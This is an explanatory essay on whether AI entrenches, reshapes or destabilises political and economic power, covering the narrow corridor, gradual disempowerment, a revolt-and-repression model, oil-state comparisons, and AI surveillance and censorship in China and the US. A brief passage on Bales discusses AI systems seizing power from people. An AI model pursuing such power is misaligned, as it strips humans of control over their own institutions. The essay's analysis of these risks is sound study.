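# Whether AI entrenches or destabilises existing power, and whether disruption or control comes first

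## What it means for AI to entrench, reshape or destabilise power

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change who holds political and economic power, and how firmly they hold it. Some writers expect advanced AI to make present governments and large companies almost impossible to remove. Others expect power to pass to new holders, or the institutions needed to govern to weaken generally. Much of the disagreement is about whether mass unemployment and cheap cyberattacks would arrive before or after governments have working systems of automated surveillance and control.

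The usual definition of power comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who described it as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, draw on Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. AI can strengthen whoever gives the orders, but it can also strengthen or weaken the people who might refuse them, so a forecast must account for both. Incumbents are those who hold power now: governments, ruling parties, large companies and their leaders.

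Entrenching incumbents means making them harder to remove or constrain. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a US think tank, gives China as an example in his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). During the Arab Spring, protesters used social media to organise against several governments, some of which fell. China's leaders studied the revolts and expanded internet surveillance. When chatbots appeared, Chinese regulators drafted rules that would require providers to verify their users and would ban content that "subverts state power". A ruling party is harder to remove if it can keep chatbots from helping its opponents and find out who asked for help.

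Reshaping power means moving it to different holders while order holds. Ride-hailing is a small, completed example. City commissions used to control the taxi trade through licensing. Companies such as Uber then matched riders with drivers directly, used ratings in place of licences, and applied machine learning to waiting times and routes. According to Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from roughly 90% to 10% in five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to competing private platforms while people could still get rides.

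To destabilise is to weaken the ability of any institution to govern. In *The Narrow Path*, a podcast interview published by the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond gives the example of a court system in a country where everyone has an AI lawyer. Suing becomes nearly free, so people sue constantly, and courts that still employ human stenographers cannot keep up. This could happen without anyone breaking the law or wanting to harm the courts. The example is hypothetical, and courts might respond with AI tools of their own.

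### The narrow corridor

Who holds power is a separate question from whether the people under them are free. A widely used way to think about that freedom comes from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. They argue that liberty starts with freedom from violence and intimidation, so people need both a state to protect them from one another and some means of restraining that state. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu says that a society that is too weak leads to despotism, while one that is too strong leaves the state unable to protect its citizens.

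The term Leviathan comes from Thomas Hobbes, who used it for the sovereign state. A despotic Leviathan dominates its society, and Robinson gave China as the example in an interview with Nick Spencer. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order or protect its citizens, as in Yemen or Lebanon. The narrow corridor between them is the balance of strong state and strong society in which liberty survives.

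An absent Leviathan does not leave people free, because communities without a state to keep the peace tend to keep it themselves through restrictive customs, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the "cage of norms". Hammond makes the same point by comparing Switzerland with Afghanistan. Both have mountains and clans, and Switzerland is among the most decentralised countries, but it has dependable institutions and ranks near the top of indices of freedom. Afghanistan's weak state let the Taliban impose order through repression.

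*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) describes a graph with the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state on the vertical axis. The corridor follows the diagonal and widens towards the top right, because liberty is easier to sustain once both are strong. A country stays inside the corridor only if the two grow together. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place. A Cato Institute review of their book explains that the state has to grow to meet new public demands, and society's power has to grow to keep the state in check.

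It is unclear how well anyone can measure this. The book doesn't plot any country's path, because scoring centuries of history takes an enormous amount of judgment. Songhori had four language models score the power of society and the state in twelve countries, decade by decade, on scales from 0 to 10. In one model's scores, India ended at about 8.0 for society and 8.5 for the state, and Lebanon at 4.8 and 1.9. Most countries landed where the book would put them, but Zambia, which Songhori had expected to find among the weak states, landed inside the corridor. For society's power, the scores closely tracked V-Dem, an established expert index, in several countries, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for China, though the models had very probably seen V-Dem in training. For the state's power, changes from one decade to the next showed almost no relation to the V-Dem measure Songhori chose, which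 covers only control of territory. The corridor is therefore useful for reasoning about directions of movement, but nobody has established where its boundaries are.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches or beats 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They see AGI pushing societies out of the corridor on either side.

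The push towards a despotic Leviathan comes from greater state capacity, above all from cheaper surveillance. Police now tend to review camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but a model could analyse every feed continuously. Officials could then enforce to the letter many laws that legislators wrote expecting some discretion. Bullock and colleagues point to Tesla's 2022 recall of its self-driving software, after the US road safety regulator objected that the cars rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions, and police mostly let it go. Automation inside government adds to the danger, since a few people at the top could direct work that once needed the cooperation of many officials.

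Capable non-state actors could push a society towards an absent Leviathan, a state too weak to govern. If AGI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than among government agencies, the state loses capacity and legitimacy relative to everyone else. Some of those groups might use AGI to manipulate elections or coordinate insurgencies. Bullock and colleagues do not regard either an absent or a despotic Leviathan as inevitable. Industrialisation also shifted the balance between state and society by making mass movements easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democratic states adapted with social insurance and formal collective bargaining.

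Both pushes can act at once, and Hammond thinks they will. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, he said that AI helps security agencies collect more data while giving individuals something like the power of a CIA agent. By Acemoglu and Robinson's logic, this need not end badly, because a state and a society that gain strength together move up the corridor to where it is wider. Trouble comes when one gains strength much faster than the other. Their framework doesn't account well for large companies. A firm whose AI everyone depends on counts as part of society, yet ordinary people may have no more control over it than over a despot.

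### Hammond's x-ray glasses

Hammond had reached a starker version of this argument two years earlier. In the first essay of *AI and Leviathan* he asks the reader to imagine that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. Nobody has broken into anyone's house, but a society built on the assumption that walls are opaque has stopped working overnight. He sees three ways to respond:

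- **New norms.** People give up on privacy and get used to being seen.
- **Adaptation.** People wear lead underwear and rebuild their homes with impenetrable walls.
- **Enforcement.** The state bans or restricts the glasses, and builds an apparatus to inspect people's eyewear and punish offenders.

Hammond rules out voluntary restraint because each person gains from owning the glasses whether or not their neighbours do. Everyone therefore ends up with a pair, even if they would all have preferred a world without any. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

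He considers the glasses "barely a metaphor". AI can already reconstruct where people are in a room from how their bodies disturb a WiFi signal, and can work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys. He argues that a large enough neural network will extract any faint signal that data contain, at a falling price. If these capabilities spread faster than the defences against them, more and more shared spaces will have to be run like airports, where everyone is inspected. Even rare misuse could be enough to cause this.

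Hammond concludes that AI puts liberal democracy on a "knife edge" between two outcomes. One is what he calls an AI Leviathan, a state that restores order through total surveillance. The other is state collapse, in which old institutions fail and faster organisations built around AI take over their work.

Hammond's second essay gives reasons to expect the fall towards collapse to come first. Liberal constitutions restrain governments more than they restrain private bodies. If a near-perfect lie detector existed, the constitutional right against self-incrimination would restrict an American prosecutor's use of it, but an employer could secretly record a worker's face and analyse it later. AI also spreads faster through private firms than through public agencies. Hammond expects these two differences to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, and he expects governments that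 notice the threat to be tempted by a totalitarian response.

Hammond's historical evidence is mixed. The printing press preceded the English Civil War and the internet preceded the Arab Spring, which fits his account of new information technology upsetting old authority. But he also cites work by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the US federal government between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraph lines spread, politicians could monitor distant officials more easily, which made the federal bureaucracy larger and more modern. He leaves open whether AI would do the same.

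The thought experiment also supports less than the image of the knife edge implies. It gives good grounds for thinking that some change must come, but not that only two outcomes are possible. In the later interview, Hammond himself said that society would probably mix all three responses. Much of the argument's force also depends on the glasses appearing suddenly. With twenty years' notice, people would have time to line many walls before the glasses arrived.

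### Chaos-producing and order-producing capabilities

Daniel Barcay, one of Hammond's interviewees, observed that the glasses cause different problems depending on who has them. If everyone has them, burglars can see which houses are empty. If only the government does, the result is corruption and overreach. The technology critic Tristan Harris built a TED talk on a similar contrast. Harris (2025) argues in *The Narrow Path* that decentralised AI probably leads to "chaos" and centralised AI to "dystopia".

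Harris sorts by who holds the technology, but sorting by what people do with it is more exact for questions of timing, since a government can launch cyberattacks and a private company can run a surveillance network. A chaos-producing capability is a use of AI that makes a society harder to govern, such as rapid job replacement or cheap cyberattacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause catastrophe. An order-producing capability is a use of AI that makes a society easier to monitor and control, such as the face recognition used by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and described in Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025). Neither term implies that a use is good or bad, since dissidents who hide from a dictatorship's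 police make their country harder to govern, and a welfare office that finds every eligible family makes its country easier to govern.

The terms apply to uses of AI because the same model can be used to entrench power or to destabilise it. A tax authority could use a model that reads financial records well to untangle the returns of rich individuals, which Bullock and colleagues note are too complicated for the simple software that now selects poorer Americans for audit. An accountant could use the same model to devise partnerships too convoluted for any auditor to understand. Bullock and colleagues call this contest a "legibility arms race", using the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how much of a society its government can see. The outcome depends on who adopts the model sooner and uses it better.

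Adoption takes time, and Bullock and colleagues warn against confusing what AI can do with what people have deployed, or deployment with economic effect. They cite a field evaluation in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed in person that the firms did not exist. But the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the model's warnings, so for a while the model did little to help the state enforce order.

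The adoption lag is the time between a capability existing and its being used widely enough to matter. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan illustrates these stages with programming in slides of the same title. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals who build simple apps with it are early adopters, and software tailored to each person would come later, once habits had adapted.

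The lag can be short where an institution already owns the tools. ICE could use border technology on city streets without waiting for a new system. By July 2026, ICE officials across the agency had access to face recognition apps and location data harvested from smartphones, according to a leaked document obtained by the news site 404 Media and described by Tim Cushing for Techdirt. Any assessment of whether disruption or control comes first must compare deployed uses on both sides, rather than weigh a laboratory demonstration against a working police database.

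### The main positions

Four expectations recur. One is entrenchment. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments that live on taxes from AI capital will lose their reason to attend to citizens. Others fear new rulers. Stead and Hobbs describe a single actor or small group, possibly the leadership of an AI company, using AI to disempower most people and then becoming impossible to dislodge. Hammond, in a forecast that runs into the 2040s, expects fragmentation by default, with slow governments breaking up or shrinking to a few core tasks while private bodies take over security and settle disputes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to spread over decades, slowly enough for institutions to absorb it as they absorbed electricity and the internet. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, share some of their scepticism and mock writers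 who treat AGI as a universal solvent for human institutions.

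## Why rulers need the public, and what automation changes

Forecasts that AI will entrench existing power depend on a view of why incumbents have ever had to give way. People have leverage because others need their work, taxes, service or consent. Much of this leverage comes from ordinary activities, such as going to work, that few people think of as political.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish two ways people keep large institutions working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting. The other is unintended and follows from the institutions' need for people. They suspect that the second matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

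Rulers' dependence on the public starts with work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Companies produce what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and they have money mainly because employers need their labour. A government that taxes those earnings gains when its citizens become more productive, so it has a reason to build schools. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that states which needed motivated soldiers from the general population also had reason to extend political rights. They also argue that investment in education and the rule of law under autocratic governments helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two generations later.

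Rulers need consent as well. Most people pay their taxes and obey the law without anyone forcing them, and no state could easily force everyone. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police and army, and they can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

### When AI does the work

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over that judgment too, across nearly all cognitive work. A firm that keeps people in charge would then lose to competitors that don't. Copying a trained AI system takes only computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, and the employer must pay at least the minimum wage and social security contributions. Students and employers also have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to replace,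 which could speed up the change.

The public loses economic leverage as wages shrink. Strikers can't stop production if AI can do their jobs, and a company loses little from a boycott by people with little money. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher result. In relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or state payments, but their share of the economy and their influence over it shrink. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some households can no longer afford necessities even though economic statistics look strong.

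Their argument about the state is similar. If taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, the treasury no longer gains much from educating people. If AI also replaces soldiers and officials, fewer people can refuse orders. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret might become too complicated for citizens to contest without AI help. Elections could continue while politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the existing law is.

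*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that anyone who wants to carry out a very large project must now persuade a great many people that it is worthwhile, or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. An AI workforce would not need persuading in the same way.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would move the problem from the economy to the state. The government would no longer rely on citizens for revenue, but they would rely on it for their income, which would give it leverage over them.

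Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US income stayed near 60% through electrification and computing, both of which eliminated many kinds of job. A sceptic could cite this figure against their argument. They reply that displaced workers moved up to more complex tasks, which won't be possible if AI can do those tasks as well. Their conclusion therefore depends on AI becoming a substitute for almost all human work, including the new work that automation creates.

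### When revolt pays

People whose work nobody needs might still threaten to overthrow the government. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), built a model of that threat, several years before their work on the narrow corridor. A rich minority rules, and a poor majority can revolt. The rich receive a share θ (theta) of all income. A revolution destroys a share μ (mu) of the economy, and the poor then divide whatever is left among themselves. With total income Y:

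- without a revolt, the poor have (1 − θ)Y between them;
- after a revolt, they have (1 − μ)Y;
- revolt pays when (1 − μ)Y > (1 − θ)Y, which simplifies to **θ > μ**.

The same number of poor people share the income whether or not they revolt, so their number cancels out. They gain from revolt when the rich hold a larger share of income than the revolution would destroy. The model assumes that a revolt always succeeds if enough people join, and that nobody can share the gains without taking part. Real revolutions don't reliably meet either condition.

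The rich can concede by transferring enough income to the poor to make revolt pointless, or they can repress, which destroys a fraction κ (kappa) of everyone's income. Suppose total income is 100 and the rich, a tenth of the population, receive 50 of it (θ = 0.5). A revolution would destroy 40 (μ = 0.4) and leave the poor with 60, which is more than the 50 they have now, so they would revolt. A transfer of 10 would give them the same 60 without a revolt and leave the rich with 40. A flat income tax of 25%, shared equally among the whole population, would achieve this if it cost nothing to collect. If repression destroys 30% of income, it leaves the rich with 35, so they concede. If it destroys only 10%, it leaves them with 45, so they repress. In general, when taxes cost nothing to collect and a concession is possible, the rich prefer repression if κ is less than (θ − μ)/θ.

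This assumes that the poor believe the offer. Threats of revolt tend to come during a war or a slump and then pass, after which the rich can cancel the transfer. Suppose the poor see only a one-in-five chance that the rich will keep their word. Even a promise to share all income equally, which would raise the poor's total from 50 to 90, then has an expected gain of only 8, less than the 10 they could gain by revolting. The rich must either repress the poor or give them the vote, which lets the majority set taxes after the danger has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why elites sometimes create democracies they don't want. This happens only at intermediate levels of inequality. In a fairly equal society the poor wouldn't benefit from a revolt, and in a very unequal one democracy would cost the rich so much that they prefer to repress.

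The historical record gives this account some support. In his lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, Acemoglu (2026) notes that most countries that democratised in nineteenth-century Europe and twentieth-century Latin America did so amid social unrest. He also lists rival theories, including one in which elites extended the vote because they profited from a better-educated workforce. Automation would weaken that motive too. Research he co-wrote in 2013 found that democracies collect more tax but reduce inequality little, if at all, which fits poorly with a model in which the poor want the vote to redistribute income.

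### An illustration with AI

AI could change all three quantities. If profits go to the owners of AI systems and wages fall, θ rises and the poor have more to gain from revolt. The share destroyed, μ, could also rise if production depends on data centres that rebels could not run or that rulers could shut down. Repression could become cheaper because automated surveillance lets a government find organisers without disrupting everyone else, and because frightening or imprisoning workers reduces output less when machines do the work.

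The numbers below are invented to show how the parts interact. Total income is 100 in every row, although AI would presumably increase it.

| Case | θ | μ | κ | Poor, no revolt | Poor after revolt | Rich if they concede | Rich if they repress | Best choice for the rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 35 | Concede |
| Income shifts to AI owners | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 56 | Repress |
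| Revolt also destroys more | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 56 | Concede a little |
| Repression also gets cheaper | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 76 | Repress |
| Revolt destroys more still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 20 | 15 | No need | No need | Do nothing |

Rising inequality alone is enough to make the rich switch from making concessions to using repression, because a poorer majority costs more to buy off. In the last row, the poor are as badly off as in the row above, but the rich can ignore them because a revolt would leave the poor with even less. A society might therefore be calm because its people have lost their leverage.

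Whether automation would raise or lower μ is the least certain part. Past revolutions killed or drove out skilled people the economy needed, but an automated factory might run just as well for new owners. In that case, AI would make revolt more attractive. The model also takes each group's income as given, so it leaves out strikes, which may be the form of leverage that automation weakens most directly. It also assumes that repression works. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast China in 1989, where tanks crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square, with Romania later that year, where the army sided with the demonstrators.

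### The comparison with oil states

Some governments get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' earnings. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI which can replace human labour would put many more governments in this position. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5% in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether that figure rises towards the levels in oil states.

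Drago and Laine expect governments and companies with such incomes to stop investing in people, because it would no longer pay. A common objection is that some jobs are safe because customers will want a human, as most parents would with a teacher. They reply that this demand won't protect teachers' jobs if nobody with money has a reason to fund schools. They also expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect. Oil states know that their wells will run dry, and they still need people to run the ministries and guard the pipelines, while AI keeps improving and could do those jobs itself.

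But oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 both received slightly over $8,000 per person in resource income, and each country's autocrat had been in power since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and most of its people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, which is close to what the revolution condition would predict.

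Drago and Laine don't find Oman's example very reassuring, because a ruler who shares wealth out of fear of revolt can stop once the threat fades. They expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to reduce that threat, and they conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

### Does oil money protect autocrats?

The comparison depends on whether oil income harms democracy, which researchers have debated for over two decades. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for other types of commodity. Ross found some support for three explanations: governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, they can fund stronger security forces, and growth from oil may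 not bring the social changes that usually accompany rising incomes.

Comparisons between countries can mislead because some older feature of a country might explain both its reliance on oil and its form of government. Saudi Arabia, for example, differs from Denmark in much more than oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, to see whether each became more authoritarian as it relied more on resources. They found no such link, and many of their tests pointed to a "resource blessing".

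Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis with the same data and statistical models, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. For the period up to the 1970s, they also found no strong evidence of a curse. After that, oil wealth strongly reduced the chance that an autocracy would become a democracy. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without substantial oil income democratised at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it democratised more than twice as often as countries with it, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only producers with at least $500 of oil income per person.

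They also found that one of Haber and Menaldo's arguments lacked a proper comparison. Haber and Menaldo had concluded that resources might have harmed only eight of 53 resource-reliant states, because most of the 53 became more democratic over time. But much of the world was becoming more democratic in those years, and the oil states moved toward democracy much less than other states did, which suggests a resource curse.

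Andersen and Ross trace the change to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a few Western oil companies kept most of the profits from wells in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, mostly during the 1970s, and the income went to rulers. Michael Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but he and Andersen used their opponents' data, and their result held for any break year between 1982 and 1990. Their explanation fits both sets of results better than the claim that oil has never mattered. The effect varies, though. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours.

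The history of oil nationalisation suggests that the political effects of AI profits depend greatly on whether companies or governments collect them. While AI companies keep most of the money, the situation is closer to the era of the oil majors, when oil income did not yet protect local rulers. The resource curse would become a danger once governments took a large share through taxes or ownership, as most plans for sharing AI wealth require. The oil evidence is mainly about autocracies that failed to become democracies, so it gives good reason to expect AI income to help entrench existing dictators, but much weaker reason to expect it to turn established democracies into dictatorships.

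Norway is the usual example of a democracy that found oil and stayed democratic. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the oil income on the public's behalf, holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept the example but doubt that many countries could copy it, because Norway already had decades of stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press when it discovered oil. In a model described by Princeton University, regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to avoid the resource curse, though a fall in commodity prices can still push a diversified region into it. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that Drago and Laine's comparison of Norway with the Congo can't prove that good institutions made the difference, because the two countries differ in too many other ways.

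Norway is also a weaker test than it looks, because its government has always needed its people. About 70% of state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still do the country's work.

### Votes and ownership after the need has gone

The Norwegian case suggests a more general reply, that people may keep political rights after the conditions that won them have disappeared. Acemoglu and Robinson's own theory supports this, because in it the vote is valuable to the poor precisely when they can no longer threaten revolt. In his slides, Acemoglu distinguishes de facto power, such as the ability to fill the streets, from de jure power, which comes from formal institutions and tends to last longer. On this view, citizens who already have the vote hold a form of power that automation does not directly remove.

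The same slides contain a less reassuring result, from a model that Acemoglu and Robinson published in 2008. In it, landowners can spend money on de facto power, for example through lobbying, while democracy gives citizens a fixed advantage. Each landowner keeps spending until a little more influence is no longer worth the price. Since winning is worth the same to them in a democracy as in a dictatorship, they spend just enough more in a democracy to cancel the citizens' advantage, and they get their way equally often under both. They win more often if the same money buys more influence, which AI-written lobbying and propaganda might make possible. But the result assumes that landowners can buy influence as freely in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If democracy limits what money can do, they win less often there and democracy is more likely to last.

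80,000 Hours also worries that elections every few years could have little influence if AI changed the economy much faster than that. But it says existing laws and institutions might hold, competition between AI companies could keep good models available to everyone, and AI might make it easier for governments to learn what citizens want.

People could also keep their assets after the economy stops needing their labour. Those who hold shares in AI companies, directly or through a public fund, would have an income that did not depend on their work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people well off, but they class it as relative disempowerment if people no longer make the important economic decisions. Shares are also safe only while courts enforce their owners' rights. Still, someone who owns an asset is harder to pressure than someone who receives a monthly payment that the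 government can stop, so how a country shares AI wealth could matter as much as the amount.

### Doubts about disempowerment

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes power to do things from power over other people. A researcher who cures cancer gains the first kind, and her patients may too, because one person's gain in ability need not reduce anyone else's. So the rise of powerful AI does not by itself disempower people. Anyone who claims that it will must show how the new power would be won or used at people's expense.

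Bales is writing about AI systems that seize power for themselves, so his argument applies only in part to human rulers who use AI. He argues that force is risky and invites retaliation, so even a much stronger party may do better by trading. A government with an AI workforce might likewise do better by keeping its citizens content than by subduing them. But trade requires each side to have something the other wants, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the public will have nothing to offer. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment depend on speculative claims about very capable AI, and that the question remains open.

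In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse, so that each loss of influence leads to another and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to see what is happening, organise and fight, as they have over earlier technologies. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. If he is right, the public might demand lasting rights and a share of ownership while employers and governments still need its work.

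Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They reply that companies would spend their growing profits on shaping policy and public opinion, which would weaken resistance as it formed. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a struggle, but his historical examples cannot show who would win it, because past movements faced governments that could watch only a few of their members at a time.

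## Surveillance, censorship and propaganda

Most dissidents have been protected by a shortage of people to monitor them, even where governments could collect information about everyone. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was gathering communications on an enormous scale. James Ball, who reported on the leaks for the *Guardian*, recalls in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that when the agency tried to show Congress what it had gained, it could offer only a single donation of $8,500 to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. He argues that the NSA collected far more than it could analyse, and that existing language models could now do the analysis.

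### From collecting data to making arrests

Police who want to stop a protest before it starts have to collect data, identify the people in it, work out what they intend, choose whom to pursue and then act. Most of the detailed evidence on how AI changes these steps comes from China. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, examined procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and official announcements. Chinese agencies and their suppliers have reasons to exaggerate, so these documents are better evidence of what the state is buying than of how well the technology works.

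Collecting surveillance data depends mainly on sensors. In 2024 police in the Chinese city of Jiujiang reported deploying more than 560 drones, covering 4,200 square kilometres. Language models add little to collection, but they let the police use more of the data. Commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because serving such small language groups earns little money. The Chinese state is therefore backing models that can monitor text, audio and video in those languages.

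Police once had to identify a stranger in a photograph by showing it to people who might know them. Facial recognition software, which is older than language models, compares the face with a database. Tracing an anonymous social media account takes more work. Ball explains that someone who once linked a TikTok account to a shop to get a discount may have tied the account to their real name in commercial data that US agencies can legally buy. An investigator could always have made that connection by hand, but a language model could make it for thousands of accounts.

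Working out what people intend used to take the most skilled labour, because analysts had to read or listen to conversations and understand the context. Fujian's prison administration said in 2025 that it was using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to profile prisoners from their communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments, and to predict trends. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial recognition roll call that flagged prisoners who seemed angry so that a psychologist could intervene, although an angry face is weak evidence of what someone plans to do.

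Software also helps prosecutors decide whom to detain. In Shanghai, they use the 206 System, made by the technology company iFlyTek, to assess how dangerous a suspect is and whether the case meets the conditions for arrest. According to Ryan and colleagues, two academics with inside access found that decisions on detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended, but not what data or algorithm it had used.

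Targets are hard to identify even with accurate software, because there are so few of them. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are organising an illegal protest, and that software correctly flags 99% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged would be an organiser. At an hour per file, one analyst would need about fifty years to check them all. Language models could do a first reading of every file in days, which may matter more to the police than a better flagging algorithm.

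Some governments may act on a surveillance system's alerts without checking them. In Xinjiang, early versions of a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and commanders ordered officers to follow it without question. False alarms limit a state only if it cares about punishing innocent people or runs out of officers to make arrests and cells to hold people.

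AI also helps states act faster on the information they collect. In Anhui province, a system for common offences such as theft and dangerous driving reportedly cut the time prosecutors need to review a case by 50–70%. Shenzhen's courts use AI to draft judgments in civil and commercial cases once the judge has decided, and they plan to extend this to all cases. Chinese courts were already convicting nearly all defendants, with 418 acquittals in 2024 and a conviction rate of 99.7%. Ryan and colleagues therefore see AI as worsening existing abuses rather than creating new kinds. People must still make the arrests, and whether machines could replace police and soldiers is a separate question.

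### Censorship as a business

Chinese law makes companies responsible for censoring their own users, which has created a market for software that does it cheaply. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance built censorship systems for their own platforms and now sell such tools to smaller firms. Baidu's product screens text, images, audio and live video. It blocks some material, slows the spread of borderline items and raises the risk scores of repeat offenders. Tencent's product can check group messages and nicknames in workplace chat software.

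Besides deleting a post, platforms can push it down the search results or show it to fewer people, so its author may not realise that anyone has interfered. Since March 2022, Chinese regulations have required recommendation algorithms to "actively spread positive energy", which usually means promoting praise of party policy and national achievements. Readers then see official views that look popular and few signs of disagreement.

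Ryan and colleagues found that AI does much of China's online censorship but still needs human reviewers. They studied more than 100 job advertisements for censors, in which employers asked for "political acumen" and a strong sense of what might become news. Software can find a banned phrase in millions of posts, but it is poor at handling satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the party considers sensitive. The models are also trained on reviewers' decisions, so the need for reviewers may shrink.

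Chatbots let a government influence the answers people get as well as what they can find. Under a Chinese national standard, developers are to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable", and to test their models with questions covering 31 categories of risk. When ASPI's researchers showed a model from Alibaba a photograph of a protest against human rights violations in Xinjiang, the model described people "holding signs with incorrect statements", according to Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). A missing web page may make someone suspect censorship, but a fluent wrong answer gives them less reason to look further.

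### The United States and other countries

US agencies also use these tools. The immigration agency ICE uses face recognition and phone location data, and in April 2025 it agreed to pay the data analysis company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system intended to help officials select people for deportation and track whether they leave. A month earlier, the news site Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas, and would revoke the visas of those it found. Both programmes target non-citizens, who have fewer legal protections than citizens.

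Ball argues that only policy and budgets now prevent pervasive surveillance in the United States. His article opens with an imagined crackdown in which hundreds of FBI chatbots join protesters' private groups and report their plans. He argues that every component of this scenario already exists and that an administration could at least try to defend its use in court.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. Organisers held the Budapest march in June anyway, tens of thousands of people came, and the police later said they would not penalise participants. The threat of identification may deter less when a crowd is very large, because the government would have to punish many ordinary voters. Hungary also still had competitive elections and independent organisers, so the same threat might work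 better in a stricter autocracy.

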